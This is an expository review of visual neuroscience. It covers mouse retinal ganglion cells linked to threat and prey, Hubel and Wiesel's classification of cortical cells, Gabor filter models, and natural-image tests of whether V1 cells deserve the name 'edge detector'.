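The 2012 experiments did not test whether mice run when their W3 cells fire, and later work on escape points mainly to a different cell. Mice flee or freeze when a dark disc expands above them, as the shadow of a diving bird would. *Researchers Reveal Labeled Line in the Mouse Retina* describes a 2021 study from the Institute of Neuroscience in Shanghai, which Yifeng Zhang, the first author of the W3 paper, had joined by then. Removing or silencing the Off-transient alpha cells, another type of ganglion cell, stopped the mice from reacting to the disc. Activating these cells made the mice flee or freeze without a disc. *Specific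 retinal neurons regulate context-dependent defensive responses to visual threat* also reports that mice need alpha cells to escape from an expanding disc, although freezing depends on a different group of cells.

W3 cells may still contribute to this fear response. The review *On and off signaling pathways in the retina and the visual system* includes them in a pathway for it because they receive signals from the same amacrine cells as the Off-transient alpha cells. *Retinal Electrical Synapses Prime Neighbor Cells to Amplify Looming Related Threat Signals* reports that the alpha cells barely respond to objects that move sideways, and Zhang's silhouettes moved only sideways. W3 cells might therefore signal a bird cruising in the distance, and alpha cells one that is diving. To test this, experimenters would have to silence only the W3 cells and see whether mice still react to a small, distant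 bird.

Kim, Soto and Kerschensteiner (2015), in *An excitatory amacrine cell detects object motion*, describe W3 cells more plainly, as responding selectively to the movements of small objects. Their description does not mention predators. Zhang and colleagues identified the W3 cell with a rabbit cell that physiologists had long called the "local edge detector", so the same type of cell may have one name that refers to an edge and another that refers to an owl.

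Small moving objects also excite more than one type of cell in the mouse. *Three Small-Receptive-Field Ganglion Cells in the Mouse Retina* (Jacoby and Schwartz, 2017) describes three more On-Off types with small receptive fields, each with its own preferences for size, speed and object movement. A later stage of the brain could get more information about an object by comparing the responses of these types than from any one type alone.

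### Which cells a hunting mouse needs

Mice also hunt insects, so a cell that responds to small moving things could help them find food. Johnson, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2021), in *Cell-type-specific binocular vision guides predation in mice*, directly tested the role of ganglion cells in hunting. They filmed mice with five cameras and found that the mice tilt their heads to keep a cricket in the area that both eyes see. To combine the two eyes' views, the brain relies on a small group of ganglion cells whose fibres run to the same side of the brain as the eye, while most fibres cross to the other side. This group makes up less than 2% of the roughly 50,000 ganglion cells in each eye and includes only nine of the 40 or more types.

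Johnson and colleagues bred mice in which these cells were vulnerable to diphtheria toxin, and injected the toxin into both eyes. The toxin killed about 82% of these cells and spared the other ganglion cells. The average time to catch a cricket rose from 20 to 39 seconds. The mice noticed crickets and began to chase them as quickly as before, but only 30% of their approaches ended in contact, compared with 52% in normal mice. They caught the cricket in 25% of contacts, compared with 46% in normal mice.

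Two controls make this result convincing. The mice's pupils still responded normally to light and their eyes followed moving stripes, so the toxin had not damaged their vision in general. In other mice, the team used a different substance to kill about 15% of all ganglion cells, regardless of type, and this much larger loss did not affect hunting.

To find out which of the nine types might signal a cricket, the team recorded from them while a dark bar of 5.7° by 2.2° moved across a bright background. The bar matched the size and speed of crickets as seen by approaching mice. Five types reliably distinguished the bar from an empty screen, two by firing more and three by firing less. A label based only on what excites a cell would have missed the three that fired less.

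None of the five resembles a bug detector. Four are ordinary contrast cells, which respond to many kinds of local differences in brightness, and the fifth fires less in response to almost any change. The team recorded from only two to five cells of each type and compared the bar only with a blank background, so the recordings don't show how the cells respond to leaves or shadows. The injections removed all nine types together, so the experiment cannot show which of the five the mice need.

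The cells that Johnson and colleagues removed did not include W3 cells or other detectors of small movements. These detectors might help a mouse notice a cricket, since the injections did not affect that stage. They would need a fairly still background, which the mouse's own behaviour may provide. *Visual pursuit behavior in mice maintains the pursued prey* reports that hunting mice keep their prey on the part of the retina where their own movement shifts the image least.

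### A new role for a cell "suppressed by contrast"

The fifth of Johnson's prey-signalling types is the transient suppressed-by-contrast cell. It fires steadily and pauses briefly when the light in its receptive field brightens or dims. Its name describes what silences it but not what might excite it. In *Circuit mechanisms of a retinal ganglion cell with stimulus dependent response latency*, Mani and Schwartz (2017) called what appears to be the same type the "ON delayed" cell, because it responds unusually late when a light comes on.

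In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* (2024), Höfling, Szatko and colleagues used a computer model to find a stimulus that excites this cell. They filmed outdoor scenes with a camera that recorded green and ultraviolet light, the two ranges that a mouse's light receptors detect. Then they showed 113 five-second clips to isolated retinas and used a fluorescent dye to record the activity of thousands of cells. They fitted the model, an artificial neural network, to the responses to 108 clips and tested it on the other five. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.48 with the recorded responses, compared with 0.38 for a simpler model.

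The team could then use the network to test far more stimuli than they could show to a retina. Each search began with a random film clip and repeatedly changed it in whatever way most increased one cell's predicted response. For 24 of the 36 suppressed-by-contrast cells, the search produced a clip in which ultraviolet light increased while green light decreased in the same place. Earlier experiments had missed this colour opponency, a preference in which two colours have opposite effects, in these cells.

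The model only predicts which stimulus will excite a cell most, so Höfling and colleagues tested the clips on new retinas. They used 11 clips that the search had produced for different cell types. The suppressed-by-contrast cells responded strongly to their own clip and weakly to most of the others. Electrode recordings from four more cells gave the same result. Some other cell types also responded strongly to the colour-opponent clip, but they responded to several other clips as well.

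The sky is rich in ultraviolet light and the ground in green, so the team asked whether the cell might signal that the mouse's view has moved from the ground to the sky. Their film had many sudden cuts between clips, and they compared responses to ground-to-sky cuts with responses to all other cuts. If one cut of each kind is picked at random, a suppressed-by-contrast cell responds more strongly to the ground-to-sky cut 68% of the time on average. This is the highest rate of any cell type, but not very far above the 50% expected by chance. In simulations of an eye sweeping across the horizon, the cells' advantage over other types shrank as the sweep became faster.

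The evidence for colour opponency is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a horizon detector. The test used cuts in a film instead of head movements, and no mouse had to act on the signal. Other researchers have suggested that the same cell might signal image changes caused by the mouse's own eye movements, or detect blur so that the growing eye can correct its focus. Höfling and colleagues accept that several of these ideas could be true together. They also suggest that the brain could combine the cell's signal with that of W3 or alpha cells, so that the mouse treats a small dark object as a threat in the sky but as harmless, or as prey, on the ground. They do not yet know whether the fibres of these cells meet in the brain.

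Their work on colour also exposes a weakness in the W3 experiments. Receptors for ultraviolet light dominate the lower retina, where W3 cells are densest, but Zhang's projector gave these receptors only about one seventieth as much effective light as it gave the green-sensitive ones. The W3 cells did respond to silhouettes under this light, so it was adequate for a basic test, but it could not reproduce how a bird looks to a mouse against a sky rich in ultraviolet.

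### Monkey cells sorted with noise and shown photographs

Höfling's study found a new preference in a cell type that physiologists had already defined with simple stimuli. In *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025) examined whether types defined this way remain distinct under natural input. They recorded from 936 ganglion cells in pieces of macaque retina and sorted them into 12 types using white noise, a checkerboard whose squares flicker at random. They then showed the same cells 10,000 black-and-white photographs for a tenth of a second each.

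Cells of one type had similar average responses to the photographs, and most types differed clearly in how soon their responses peaked and how long they lasted. The photographs also separated two types, "OFF 1" and "OFF 2", that were hard to tell apart by their responses to noise. Another pair was hard to tell apart with photographs but could be separated with noise. Combining both kinds of stimulus separated the types best. This favours using artificial and natural stimuli together, although the photographs had no colour or movement, and the recordings came only from the outer parts of the retina.

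Most of these types have names that imply little about what the cells detect. "Parasol" and "midget" refer to a cell's shape or size, and "OFF 1" to a response to darkening plus a serial number. Kling and colleagues showed that the cells belong in these groups, but they did not ask what the cells detect. Zhang and colleagues consider one of these types, the broad thorny cell, the macaque's counterpart of the W3 cell. It responded reproducibly to the flashed photographs, whereas the W3 cells were silent during the rat film. The comparison is loose because the flashes were very different from the film, but it gives a reason not to assume that the monkey's cell is an alarm for birds.

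Even "On" and "Off" can be unreliable labels. In *Context-dependent selectivity to natural images in the retina*, Goldin, Lefebvre and colleagues (2022) presented natural images with small random changes in brightness to ganglion cells and worked out which changes made each cell fire. They found that a single cell can signal an increase in light in one image and a decrease in another.

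## How Hubel and Wiesel's bar and edge cells got their names

When David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from the cat's visual cortex in 1958, they expected to describe its cells as "on" and "off" too. They worked in the Baltimore laboratory of Stephen Kuffler, who had shown that ganglion cells in the cat's retina have round receptive fields. In some cells, light in the centre raises the firing rate and light in the surrounding ring lowers it, and in others the effects are reversed. Hubel and Wiesel planned to map cortical cells with the small spots of light Kuffler had used, but they found cells that respond to bars and edges at a particular angle. Textbooks later listed these cells as feature detectors.

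### A shadow on the retina

In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that for about a month the cells did not respond to spots or rings. He and Wiesel projected their stimuli into the eye through a modified ophthalmoscope. To make a dark spot, they slid in a piece of glass with a black dot glued to it. One day they recorded from a single cell for nine hours. They made no progress for the first three or four, and then the cell fired rapidly as they pushed the glass into its slot. It was responding to the faint, straight shadow that the edge of the glass cast on the retina, not to the dot, and it responded only when the shadow was within a narrow range of angles.

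Hubel and Wiesel took months to rule out an optical artefact, like the rays that seem to come from street lights when one squints. The most convincing evidence was that several cells recorded one after another responded best to different angles. A flaw in the optics should have affected them all the same way.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, based their findings on 45 cells, each studied for two to nine hours. "Striate cortex" is another name for V1. One cell responded weakly to a spot 1° wide in the middle of its receptive field and not at all to a spot 8° wide that covered the whole field. A vertical slit of light, 1° by 8°, excited it strongly. The same slit had no effect when it was horizontal, although it still crossed the middle of the field.

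A map of the receptive field explains this. A vertical strip, where light excites the cell, lies between two regions where light inhibits it. The vertical slit covers the strip and misses the inhibitory regions. The horizontal slit covers only a little of the strip and much more of the inhibitory regions, so excitation and inhibition cancel.

Other fields had only two regions, side by side. Cells with these fields responded best to a boundary with light on one side and darkness on the other. In one example, moving the boundary slightly, so that light entered the inhibitory region, eliminated the response.

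### Simple, complex and hypercomplex cells

Hubel and Wiesel did not sort the cells into groups in their 1959 paper because the sample was small. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex* (1962), they divided 303 cells from 40 cats into "simple" and "complex", based on whether a map made with small spots predicted a cell's response to other shapes. In a simple cell, light has a stronger effect as it fills more of one region, and light in opposing regions cancels out, so the map usually predicts the response correctly. In a complex cell, small spots either have no effect or produce a mixed response all over the field, but a line at the right angle excites the cell almost wherever it falls in the field.

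One complex cell responded to a vertical edge anywhere in a region 16° long. It fired when an edge with light on its left appeared, and when an edge with light on its right disappeared. It responded poorly or not at all to slits, perhaps because the effects of a slit's two opposite edges cancelled. Scattered light made it hard to project a really dark bar. Another cell responded only weakly to any projected shape, but fired strongly when the experimenters put a strip of black tape on the bright screen. Of the 70 complex cells, 50 responded best to slits, 14 to edges and six to dark bars, though the last number might have been higher with better equipment.

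Hubel and Wiesel described "hypercomplex" cells in 1965, in areas of the cat's cortex beyond V1. To identify one, the experimenter lengthens the line shown to the animal. A complex cell keeps responding when the line extends beyond its receptive field, but a hypercomplex cell responds less or stops. In *Receptive Fields and Functional Architecture of Monkey Striate Cortex* (1968), they reported simple, complex and hypercomplex cells in V1 of rhesus macaques.

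| Class | Defining test | Cat, 1962 (303 cells) | Rhesus macaque, 1968 (272 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | A map made with spots predicts the response to lines | 233 | 25 |
| Complex | A line at the right angle works anywhere in the field | 70 | 177 |
| Hypercomplex | The response falls when the line is too long | Not yet described | 53 |

These numbers depend partly on how Hubel and Wiesel tested the cells. They had studied 117 of the cat's 233 simple cells mainly with moving stimuli, without fully mapping their receptive fields, and they accepted that some might be complex. In the monkey, simple cells were probably too small to record easily, so 25 is likely an underestimate. The cat's V1 also contained hypercomplex cells. Hubel and Wiesel thought they had missed them because their lines were too long to excite these cells, or had counted them as complex because a line happened to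 be the right length.

The hypercomplex class did not last in its original form. Mollon describes work by Dreher in 1972 on cells that responded less to long lines but otherwise behaved like simple cells. Two years later, Rose argued that many ordinary simple and complex cells also respond more to short bars than to long ones, with no clear boundary marking a separate class. By 1981 Hubel thought "simple end-stopped" and "complex end-stopped" were better names.

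### How the cells might be connected

Hubel and Wiesel also proposed how each class could arise from the one before. Signals from the eye reach V1 through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain whose cells have round receptive fields like those of ganglion cells. If geniculate cells whose "on" centres lie in a row all excite the same cortical cell, that cell has the long, narrow field of a simple cell. A slit of light along the row excites all the geniculate cells at once, while a slit across it excites only a few.

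A complex cell could receive excitation from many simple cells that share a preferred angle but have fields in slightly different places. An edge at that angle would then excite at least some of them wherever it fell in the complex cell's field, which corresponds to the "or" in Barlow's rule. A hypercomplex cell could receive excitation from one complex cell and inhibition from others whose fields lie beyond the ends of its own. This inhibition corresponds to the rule's "and not".

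Complex cells are less selective than the simple cells that supposedly excite them, because they respond to a line in many positions. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that this could help the brain recognise a shape wherever it falls on the retina. They wrote that their wiring diagrams "should not be interpreted literally", and in 1968 they called the hierarchy "possibly over-simplified".

By 1977 there was good evidence against the simplest version of the proposed wiring. Mollon reports that some complex cells responded to electrical stimulation of the optic pathway sooner than any simple cell in the same sample, so they must have received signals by a more direct route. Complex cells also often respond best to fast movements that hardly excite simple cells. These findings cast doubt on the wiring but do not affect the tests that define the classes. A cell that responds to a vertical edge anywhere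 in its field is still complex by Hubel and Wiesel's test, even if its input comes straight from the geniculate nucleus.

### From "activated by edge" to "edge detector"

In 1959 Hubel and Wiesel wrote about receptive fields and the "most effective" stimuli, and did not call any cell a detector. In 1962 they used "edge" for a stimulus in which two areas of different brightness meet in a straight line, and listed some complex cells as "activated by edge". With this phrase they made only the first of the three claims in a label, that edges excite the cell more than the other stimuli tested. They also acknowledged that they had to find effective stimuli for complex cells by trial and error, and might make the best stimulus seem more or less complicated than it was.

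The 1968 paper comes closer to the language of detectors. It attributes to each small region of V1 "a detection of movement of the contours" and, at the hypercomplex level, a detection of curvature. But each region contains many cells, and the paper does not call any single cell a detector. The results also limit how far such a name could apply. Most complex cells responded much better to one of three stimuli (slits, edges or dark bars) than to the other two, but some responded briskly to two and a few to all three.

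Textbooks and popular articles were less careful. Mollon's chapter places Hubel and Wiesel's classes in a "catalogue of the feature detectors" and describes sensory neurons as apparently designed to detect informative features, such as an object's contour. *Monday Pets*, a Scientific American column on animal research, invites readers to watch a film of the laboratory and notice the orientations of "various edge detectors".

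Calling a cell an "edge detector" adds the claims that it stays silent without an edge and that the brain uses its firing to find edges. The name also makes "edge" ambiguous, because in everyday language an edge is where an object ends, but the boundary of a shadow can excite the same cell. The line that first excited a cortical cell in Hubel and Wiesel's laboratory was a shadow.

In 1968, Hubel and Wiesel claimed that anyone who knew the image on the retina could predict "with some confidence" what most types of cell in V1 would be doing. They had tested the cells with spots, slits, edges and bars, so their evidence could not show whether this was true of a photograph.

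### Spatial frequency

From the late 1960s, other researchers described the same cells as filters. They mainly tested them with gratings, which are striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls as a sine wave. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per degree of the animal's view, so a high frequency means narrow stripes. Adding enough gratings of different frequencies, angles and positions can reproduce any image. A visual system that measured the strength of each grating could therefore describe a scene without first finding its bars and edges.

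In 1968 Fergus Campbell and John Robson proposed that human vision has separate channels for different spatial frequencies. The first recordings from single cortical cells gave this idea only modest support, because the cells responded to a fairly wide range of frequencies. De Valois, Albrecht and Thorell (1982), in *Spatial Frequency Selectivity of Cells in Macaque Visual Cortex*, measured the frequency tuning of 358 cells and found that many responded to quite narrow ranges. A V1 cell responds well over about 1.4 octaves on average (an octave is a doubling of frequency), but the range can be as narrow as half an octave or wider than two and a half. Because the cells were selective for both frequency and angle, De Valois and colleagues suggested calling them "two-dimensional spatial filters".

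Albrecht, Thorell and De Valois (1978), in *Cortical cells*, presented the dispute as a choice in their subtitle: "bar and edge detectors, or spatial frequency filters?" The usual mathematical description of a simple cell makes this choice less stark. It is the Gabor function, named after the physicist Dennis Gabor, which Stjepan Marčelja applied to simple cells in 1980. For a field with vertical stripes, it is

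*g*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*x*²/(2*a*²) − *y*²/(2*b*²)) × cos(2π*fx* + φ).

Here *x* is the distance across the stripes from the centre of the receptive field, and *y* is the distance along them. The cosine produces alternating excitatory and inhibitory stripes with spatial frequency *f*. The exponential makes them fade with distance from the centre, and *a* and *b* set how far they extend in each direction. Rotating the whole pattern changes the preferred angle. The cell's predicted response is the sum, over all points, of *g* times how much lighter (positive) or darker (negative) than average the image is there. The model predicts firing if the total is positive and inhibition if it is negative.

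The phase, φ, determines where the stripes fall. At 0°, an excitatory stripe lies in the middle with an inhibitory one on each side, as in the field that responded to a vertical slit. At 90°, the boundary between an excitatory and an inhibitory stripe lies in the middle, so an edge is a good stimulus. A "bar cell" and an "edge cell" can therefore be the same filter with different phases, and cells with intermediate phases fit neither name. The function describes the field but doesn't explain how the brain produces it. In 2012, George Azzopardi and Nicolai Petkov reported that a model built from geniculate inputs outperforms the function.

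### Bars against gratings

The Gabor function also shows why a grating can excite a cell more than a bar does. Suppose a model cell has a phase of 0° and a frequency range of 1.4 octaves. A bar that exactly covers the central excitatory stripe, and is as bright as the lightest part of the best grating, produces 59% of the response to that grating. The grating produces a larger response because it also puts dark stripes on the inhibitory regions.

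Gratings can also reveal sharper selectivity. Halving the width of the bar leaves 72% of the model's best response to a bar, while halving the width of the grating's stripes leaves only 3% of its best response to a grating. Doubling the width produces a much smaller difference, leaving 36% for the bar and 43% for the grating. An experimenter who used only bars could therefore conclude that the cell is much less selective for fine detail than gratings show.

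Some real cells show a more extreme difference. In the early 1990s, Rüdiger von der Heydt and his colleagues compared responses to gratings, bars and edges in monkeys and found cells that responded strongly to gratings but only weakly to single bars or edges. They estimated that these "grating cells" make up about 4% of the cells in V1 and 1.6% in the next area, V2. The cells' preferred frequencies ranged from 2.6 to 19 cycles per degree, and each cell responded well over a range 0.4 to 1.4 octaves wide. "Bar detector" is the wrong name for these cells, but their weak response to bars is not typical of V1.

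Lines and gratings give largely the same information about simple cells. *Spatial Summation in the Receptive Fields of Simple Cells* measured the receptive fields of cat cells with thin stationary lines, then calculated them again from the cells' responses to gratings. The two sets of profiles agreed well. If a cell adds up light and dark in the way the Gabor function assumes, its response to lines predicts its response to gratings, and vice versa. A larger response to one of them does not show that the cell's job is to detect it.

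Hubel and Wiesel's two main classes, simple and complex cells, can also be distinguished with gratings instead of bars. De Valois and colleagues showed some cells a stationary grating whose light and dark stripes repeatedly swapped places, and tested it at eight positions. A simple cell barely responded at two of them, because increases in light on one half of each region of its receptive field balanced decreases on the other half. A complex cell responded at every position and fired each time the stripes swapped. Its response does not indicate whether a light or a dark stripe has just appeared, which makes it hard to justify calling the cell a detector of light bars.

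The filter description also has difficulties. In its simplest form, each channel works independently and covers about one octave. *Striate cortex responses to periodic patterns with and without the fundamental harmonics* (Albrecht and De Valois, 1981) cites a 1975 experiment that contradicts this. Henning, Hertz and Broadbent combined gratings with four, five and six times the frequency of a coarse grating. The combined pattern and the coarse grating each made the other harder to see, although their frequencies were at least two octaves apart.

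Both sides also used artificial stimuli. Lone bars on blank screens and endless sine-wave gratings are rare outside a laboratory. If the total contrast across the image is fixed, the best stimulus even for a cell that matches the Gabor function perfectly is a copy of its receptive field, a small patch of stripes that fade towards the edges, rather than a bar or a grating. Comparing bars with gratings could therefore show which of the two excites a cell more, but not what usually makes it fire when the animal looks at a natural scene.

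### Why one cell cannot report an angle

Even a cell that responded only to edges could not report their angle by itself, because its firing also depends on contrast. Suppose that its response is

*r* = 100 × *c* × exp(−*d*²/(2 × 20²)) spikes per second,

where *c* is the contrast from 0 to 1 and *d* is the number of degrees between the edge and the cell's preferred angle. This is a bell-shaped tuning curve with a standard deviation of 20°. A full-contrast edge 20° away from the preferred angle produces 61 spikes per second. An edge at the preferred angle with 61% contrast produces exactly the same response. From this cell alone, the rest of the brain could not tell a strong edge at the wrong angle from a weaker one at the right angle.

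A second cell can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose that cell A prefers 0° and cell B prefers 40°, and that they are otherwise identical. The full-contrast edge at 20° produces 61 spikes per second in both. The 61% edge at 0° produces 61 in A but only 8 in B. Contrast multiplies both responses equally, so it cancels out when one is divided by the other, and the angle is

20° − 10° × ln(*r*<sub>A</sub>/*r*<sub>B</sub>).

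Equal responses give 20°, and responses of 61 and 8 give approximately 0°. The method still works with a realistic amount of noise. If the variance of each cell's spike count equals its mean and the cells vary independently, one second of firing at 61 spikes per second in each cell gives the angle to within about 2°.

Two cells are still not enough if the receptive field contains more than one edge. If responses to separate edges add together, two equally strong edges at 0° and 40° excite A and B equally, and the formula gives 20°, where there is no edge. A third cell that prefers 20° helps separate the two cases. It fires 65% more than A or B for a single edge at 20°, but only 7% more for two edges at 0° and 40°. Width, speed and position also affect firing, so the brain needs cells that differ in these preferences too.

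Illusions provide indirect evidence that human vision compares cells in this way. After someone looks at a tilted grating for about 30 seconds, vertical bars briefly appear to tilt in the opposite direction. Mollon explains this by assuming that the brain judges a bar's angle by which cells in a population are most active. Looking at the grating temporarily weakens the responses of cells that respond most to angles near its own, so when the vertical bars appear, the peak of activity moves to cells that respond most to angles on the other side of vertical. In a similar illusion, looking at one grating makes the stripes of another look finer or coarser than they are. The effect is strongest when the two gratings differ in frequency by half an octave to an octave, as one would expect if weakened responses shift the peak.

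## Bar and edge cells tested with natural images

Hubel and Wiesel's claim that the image on the retina predicts what most V1 cells are doing still needed testing with photographs. Apart from a few earlier attempts, physiologists only began comparing V1 cells' responses to natural scenes with predictions based on bars, spots and gratings around 2000.

Tests with natural images have confirmed in several species that a cell's response depends on orientation, so that turning a pattern in its receptive field changes its firing rate. They give much less support to the claim that the cell detects edges, which means that it fires at edges in ordinary scenes and stays silent at other things.

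### How to find a receptive field with photographs

A quick way to map a receptive field is to show the animal thousands of random patterns and average the ones that came just before a spike, which gives the spike-triggered average. The method works best with white noise, in which each pixel's brightness is independent of the others. Pixels that don't affect the cell are then light before some spikes and dark before others, so they average out to grey. The remaining pattern has the shape of the receptive field.

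In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, because most of them belong to the same surface. A pixel that doesn't affect the cell can therefore show up in the average because it resembles a neighbour that does. A hypothetical cell that responds only to the first of two pixels has true weights of (1, 0). If the correlation between the two pixels is 0.9, the average comes out as (1, 0.9), and the cell seems to respond to both.

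For a cell whose response is a weighted sum of pixel brightness, the relationship is

average = *C* × *k*,

where *k* is the list of true weights and *C* is a table of how strongly each pair of pixels varies together. Multiplying the average by the inverse of *C* undoes the effect of the correlations. In the example, it turns (1, 0.9) back into (1, 0).

This correction also magnifies errors. If noise in the recording changes the average to (1, 0.92), the corrected weights become roughly (0.9, 0.1), so an error of 0.02 has grown to about 0.1. The two pixels rarely differ, so there is little evidence about how the cell responds when they do. Photographs have the same problem in their fine detail, where contrast is low. Researchers therefore correct only for the stronger patterns. *Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* used patches of 12 by 12 pixels and corrected for only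 50 of the 144 basic patterns that add up to each patch. Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), in *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, note that the choice of cutoff directly affects the spatial frequency a cell appears to prefer. A field estimated this way is a better guide to the cell's preferred angle than to how fine its preferred stripes are.

Rust and Movshon raised a more basic objection, that removing the correlations is straightforward only if the cell's wiring is simple. When two patterns often occur together in photographs and either might excite the cell, the analysis needs an assumption about how the cell combines its inputs. Researchers usually assume that the cell applies one or more filters to the image and converts their output into a firing rate. The analysis will then produce a best-fitting filter even for a cell that does not work that way. The filter is convincing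 only if it predicts responses that the researchers did not use to estimate it.

### Simple cells in the ferret

Smyth, Willmore and colleagues (2003), in *The Receptive-Field Organization of Simple Cells in Primary Visual Cortex of Ferrets*, ran such a test on anaesthetised ferrets. They flashed photographs of natural scenes and recorded from simple cells, which Hubel and Wiesel had defined as cells whose response to a shape can be predicted from a map made with spots. The uncorrected average of the photographs that preceded a response predicted each cell's preferred grating orientation, with a correlation of 0.91. It did not predict the preferred spatial frequency, probably because coarse patterns dominate photographs and therefore their average. After correction, the correlation was 0.96 for orientation and 0.89 for spatial frequency. The corrected maps also predicted how sharply many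 of the cells were tuned.

In 2002, Dario Ringach and his colleagues used natural images to recover oriented receptive fields from monkey V1, so the long, narrow regions that Hubel and Wiesel mapped are not a by-product of testing cells with bars.

Predicting how strongly a cell will respond to each photograph is harder than predicting its best grating. Carandini and colleagues show the results for one of the ferret cells. A map made with small squares had a light-preferring region next to a dark-preferring one, and the boundary between them was slightly off horizontal. The experimenters showed the cell 500 photographs, ten times each. The photograph that drew by far the strongest response had a border at the predicted angle and place, but its light and dark sides were the wrong way round, and the cell fired when the picture disappeared instead of when it appeared.

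The standard description of a simple cell is a Gabor function, a patch of fading stripes. This function predicted the cell's responses to the 500 photographs with a correlation of 0.73, so it accounted for about 53% of the variation in those responses. If both the predictions and the responses follow a bell curve, about one in seven of the photographs predicted to excite the cell one standard deviation more than average would excite it less than average. The linear model predicted this cell's responses better than those of any other cell in the study.

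Some of the error arises because the linear model has no threshold, while a real cell does not fire until its input is strong enough. Smyth and colleagues found signs of this, and also of influences from outside the receptive field. David Tolhurst, who took part in the ferret study and wrote about it for the 2005 review, saw little evidence that such effects change a simple cell's basic "trigger features". The data support him on orientation, but they do not show whether the trigger feature is an edge, because the prediction tested was the output of a filter, and many things besides edges can produce a high output.

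### Complex cells and the alignment of gratings

The spike-triggered average fails for complex cells because they respond alike to a light bar and a dark bar, which cancel out in the average. Researchers instead use spike-triggered covariance, which measures how much the images before a spike vary. Suppose a pattern appears in a third of the frames, its negative appears in another third, and neither appears in the rest. Call its contrast 1, −1 and 0, respectively. If a cell fires at both the pattern and its negative, the average contrast before its spikes is 0, the same as in the whole film. But the average squared contrast is 1 before a spike and 2/3 in the whole film. This difference shows that the cell responds to the pattern.

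*Cortical Sensitivity to Visual Features in Natural Scenes* applied the method to anaesthetised cats, with recordings from 36 complex and 14 simple cells. The analysis found two effective patterns for 17 of 26 complex cells and one pattern for the others. All of them resembled Gabor functions. The two patterns in each pair had similar angles and stripe widths, but their phases were about 90 degrees apart. This agrees with the energy model, the standard account of complex cells, in which the response is

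*r* = *β*[(*k*<sub>1</sub> · *S*)² + (*k*<sub>2</sub> · *S*)²].

Here *S* is the image, *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are the two filters, the dot stands for the sum that gives a filter's output, and *β* is the gain, which sets how steeply the response rises. As a grating drifts across the field, one filter's output follows a cosine and the other's a sine. The squares of a cosine and a sine add to 1, so the response stays the same wherever the stripes fall.

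Carandini and colleagues describe a related study of cat complex cells, in which filters estimated from natural images predicted each cell's preferred grating angle to within 3.6 degrees on average. Orientation therefore also affects how complex cells respond to natural images. The same filters were much worse at predicting how strongly the cells responded to individual images. For most cells, the predictions were far less accurate than the noise in the recordings would have allowed.

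In the energy model, a complex cell's response to an image depends only on the output of its two filters. The cat experiments tested this by comparing each photograph with a random pattern that had the same overall contrast and produced the same output from one or both of the cell's filters. The model predicts that the cell will respond equally to both. In the 14 complex cells tested, the response rose more steeply with filter output for photographs than for random patterns. The 14 simple cells showed no such difference.

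To find the cause, the team treated each image as a sum of gratings. Photographs differ from noise in the strengths of these gratings, with the coarse ones strongest in photographs. They also differ in phase, because gratings of many frequencies change from light to dark at the same place along a sharp edge. The team made one set of images with natural strengths and random phases, which look like soft clouds with no clear contours, and another with random strengths and natural phases, which keep their edges. Only the images with natural phases made the complex cells significantly more sensitive than random patterns did.

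This is the best evidence in these studies for using the word "edge". It suggests that a complex cell responds more to a pattern at its preferred angle when the pattern is part of a sharp contour. The paper also suggests that the cells respond more to contours that are meaningful in a scene, such as the borders of objects. But natural phases also preserve the edges of shadows and surface markings, and the experiment did not compare these with the borders of objects. Each phase test included only a handful of cells.

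Results from monkeys also make it risky to generalise from the cat. *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* compares artificial textures that have the statistics of natural ones with phase-scrambled versions. On average, V1 cells fire equally to both, while cells in V2, the next area, fire more to the natural-looking textures. The cat and monkey findings can both be true, because average firing rate and the steepness of a cell's response to its own filters are different measures. Still, a preference for natural phases may not be a general property of V1.

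### Monkeys and films of natural vision

In *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons*, David, Vinje and Gallant (2004) recorded from V1 cells in awake macaques. They showed films of what a cell's receptive field would receive as the animal looked around a still black-and-white scene. These films included the changes that eye movements produce, which a flashed photograph leaves out. They also showed rapid sequences of gratings and rapid sequences of natural images without the natural timing. They fitted a separate model of each cell for each kind of stimulus.

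Each model was better at predicting new responses to the kind of stimulus it was built from than to other kinds, so a model built from gratings is less accurate when the cell is shown natural scenes. Carandini and colleagues explain that the range of angles and frequencies that excited a cell stayed roughly the same whether the stimuli were gratings or photographs, but the range that inhibited it changed in complicated ways. Gratings are therefore a fairly good guide to what makes a cell fire, but a poor guide to the "and not" terms in Barlow's rule, which keep the cell silent and which a detector needs to be specific.

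The timing of the stimulus made a larger difference than its spatial structure. With more natural timing, the cells adapted more over short periods, meaning that a recent stimulus had more effect on the response to the next one. The models described time with a linear filter, which cannot reproduce this change. They predicted about 20% of the total variance in the cells' responses to the films.

That figure understates how well the models perform, because no model can predict from the film how a cell's spike count varies from one showing to the next. David and Gallant (2005) estimated this noise and found that a related model predicted about 40% of the explainable variance. This 40% is typical of cells responding to a film, so it cannot be compared directly with the 53% for the ferret cell, which was the best cell in a study that used flashed photographs and averaged responses over ten showings.

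Films and photographs also stimulate the area around the receptive field, which a lone bar leaves blank. A pattern there does not make the cell fire by itself, but it can change the response to a pattern inside the field. Vinje and Gallant, in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, recorded from macaques viewing natural scenes and found that stimulating this area makes V1 cells more selective. An edge that excites a cell strongly on a blank screen may therefore have little effect in a full scene, so tests with isolated edges could overstate how many edges the cell would signal outdoors.

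### Why an oriented filter is not an edge detector

None of these experiments measured how often a cell fires at an edge in a photograph. The cat study used the output of a cell's own filter to decide whether an image contained the cell's preferred feature. A tree trunk against the sky produces a high output, but so can a shadow across a lawn or a stripe in an animal's coat. To test the label, someone would have to mark the edges in the photographs without knowing the cell's filter. The experimenters could then count how often the cell fired with and without an edge at the right angle in its receptive field.

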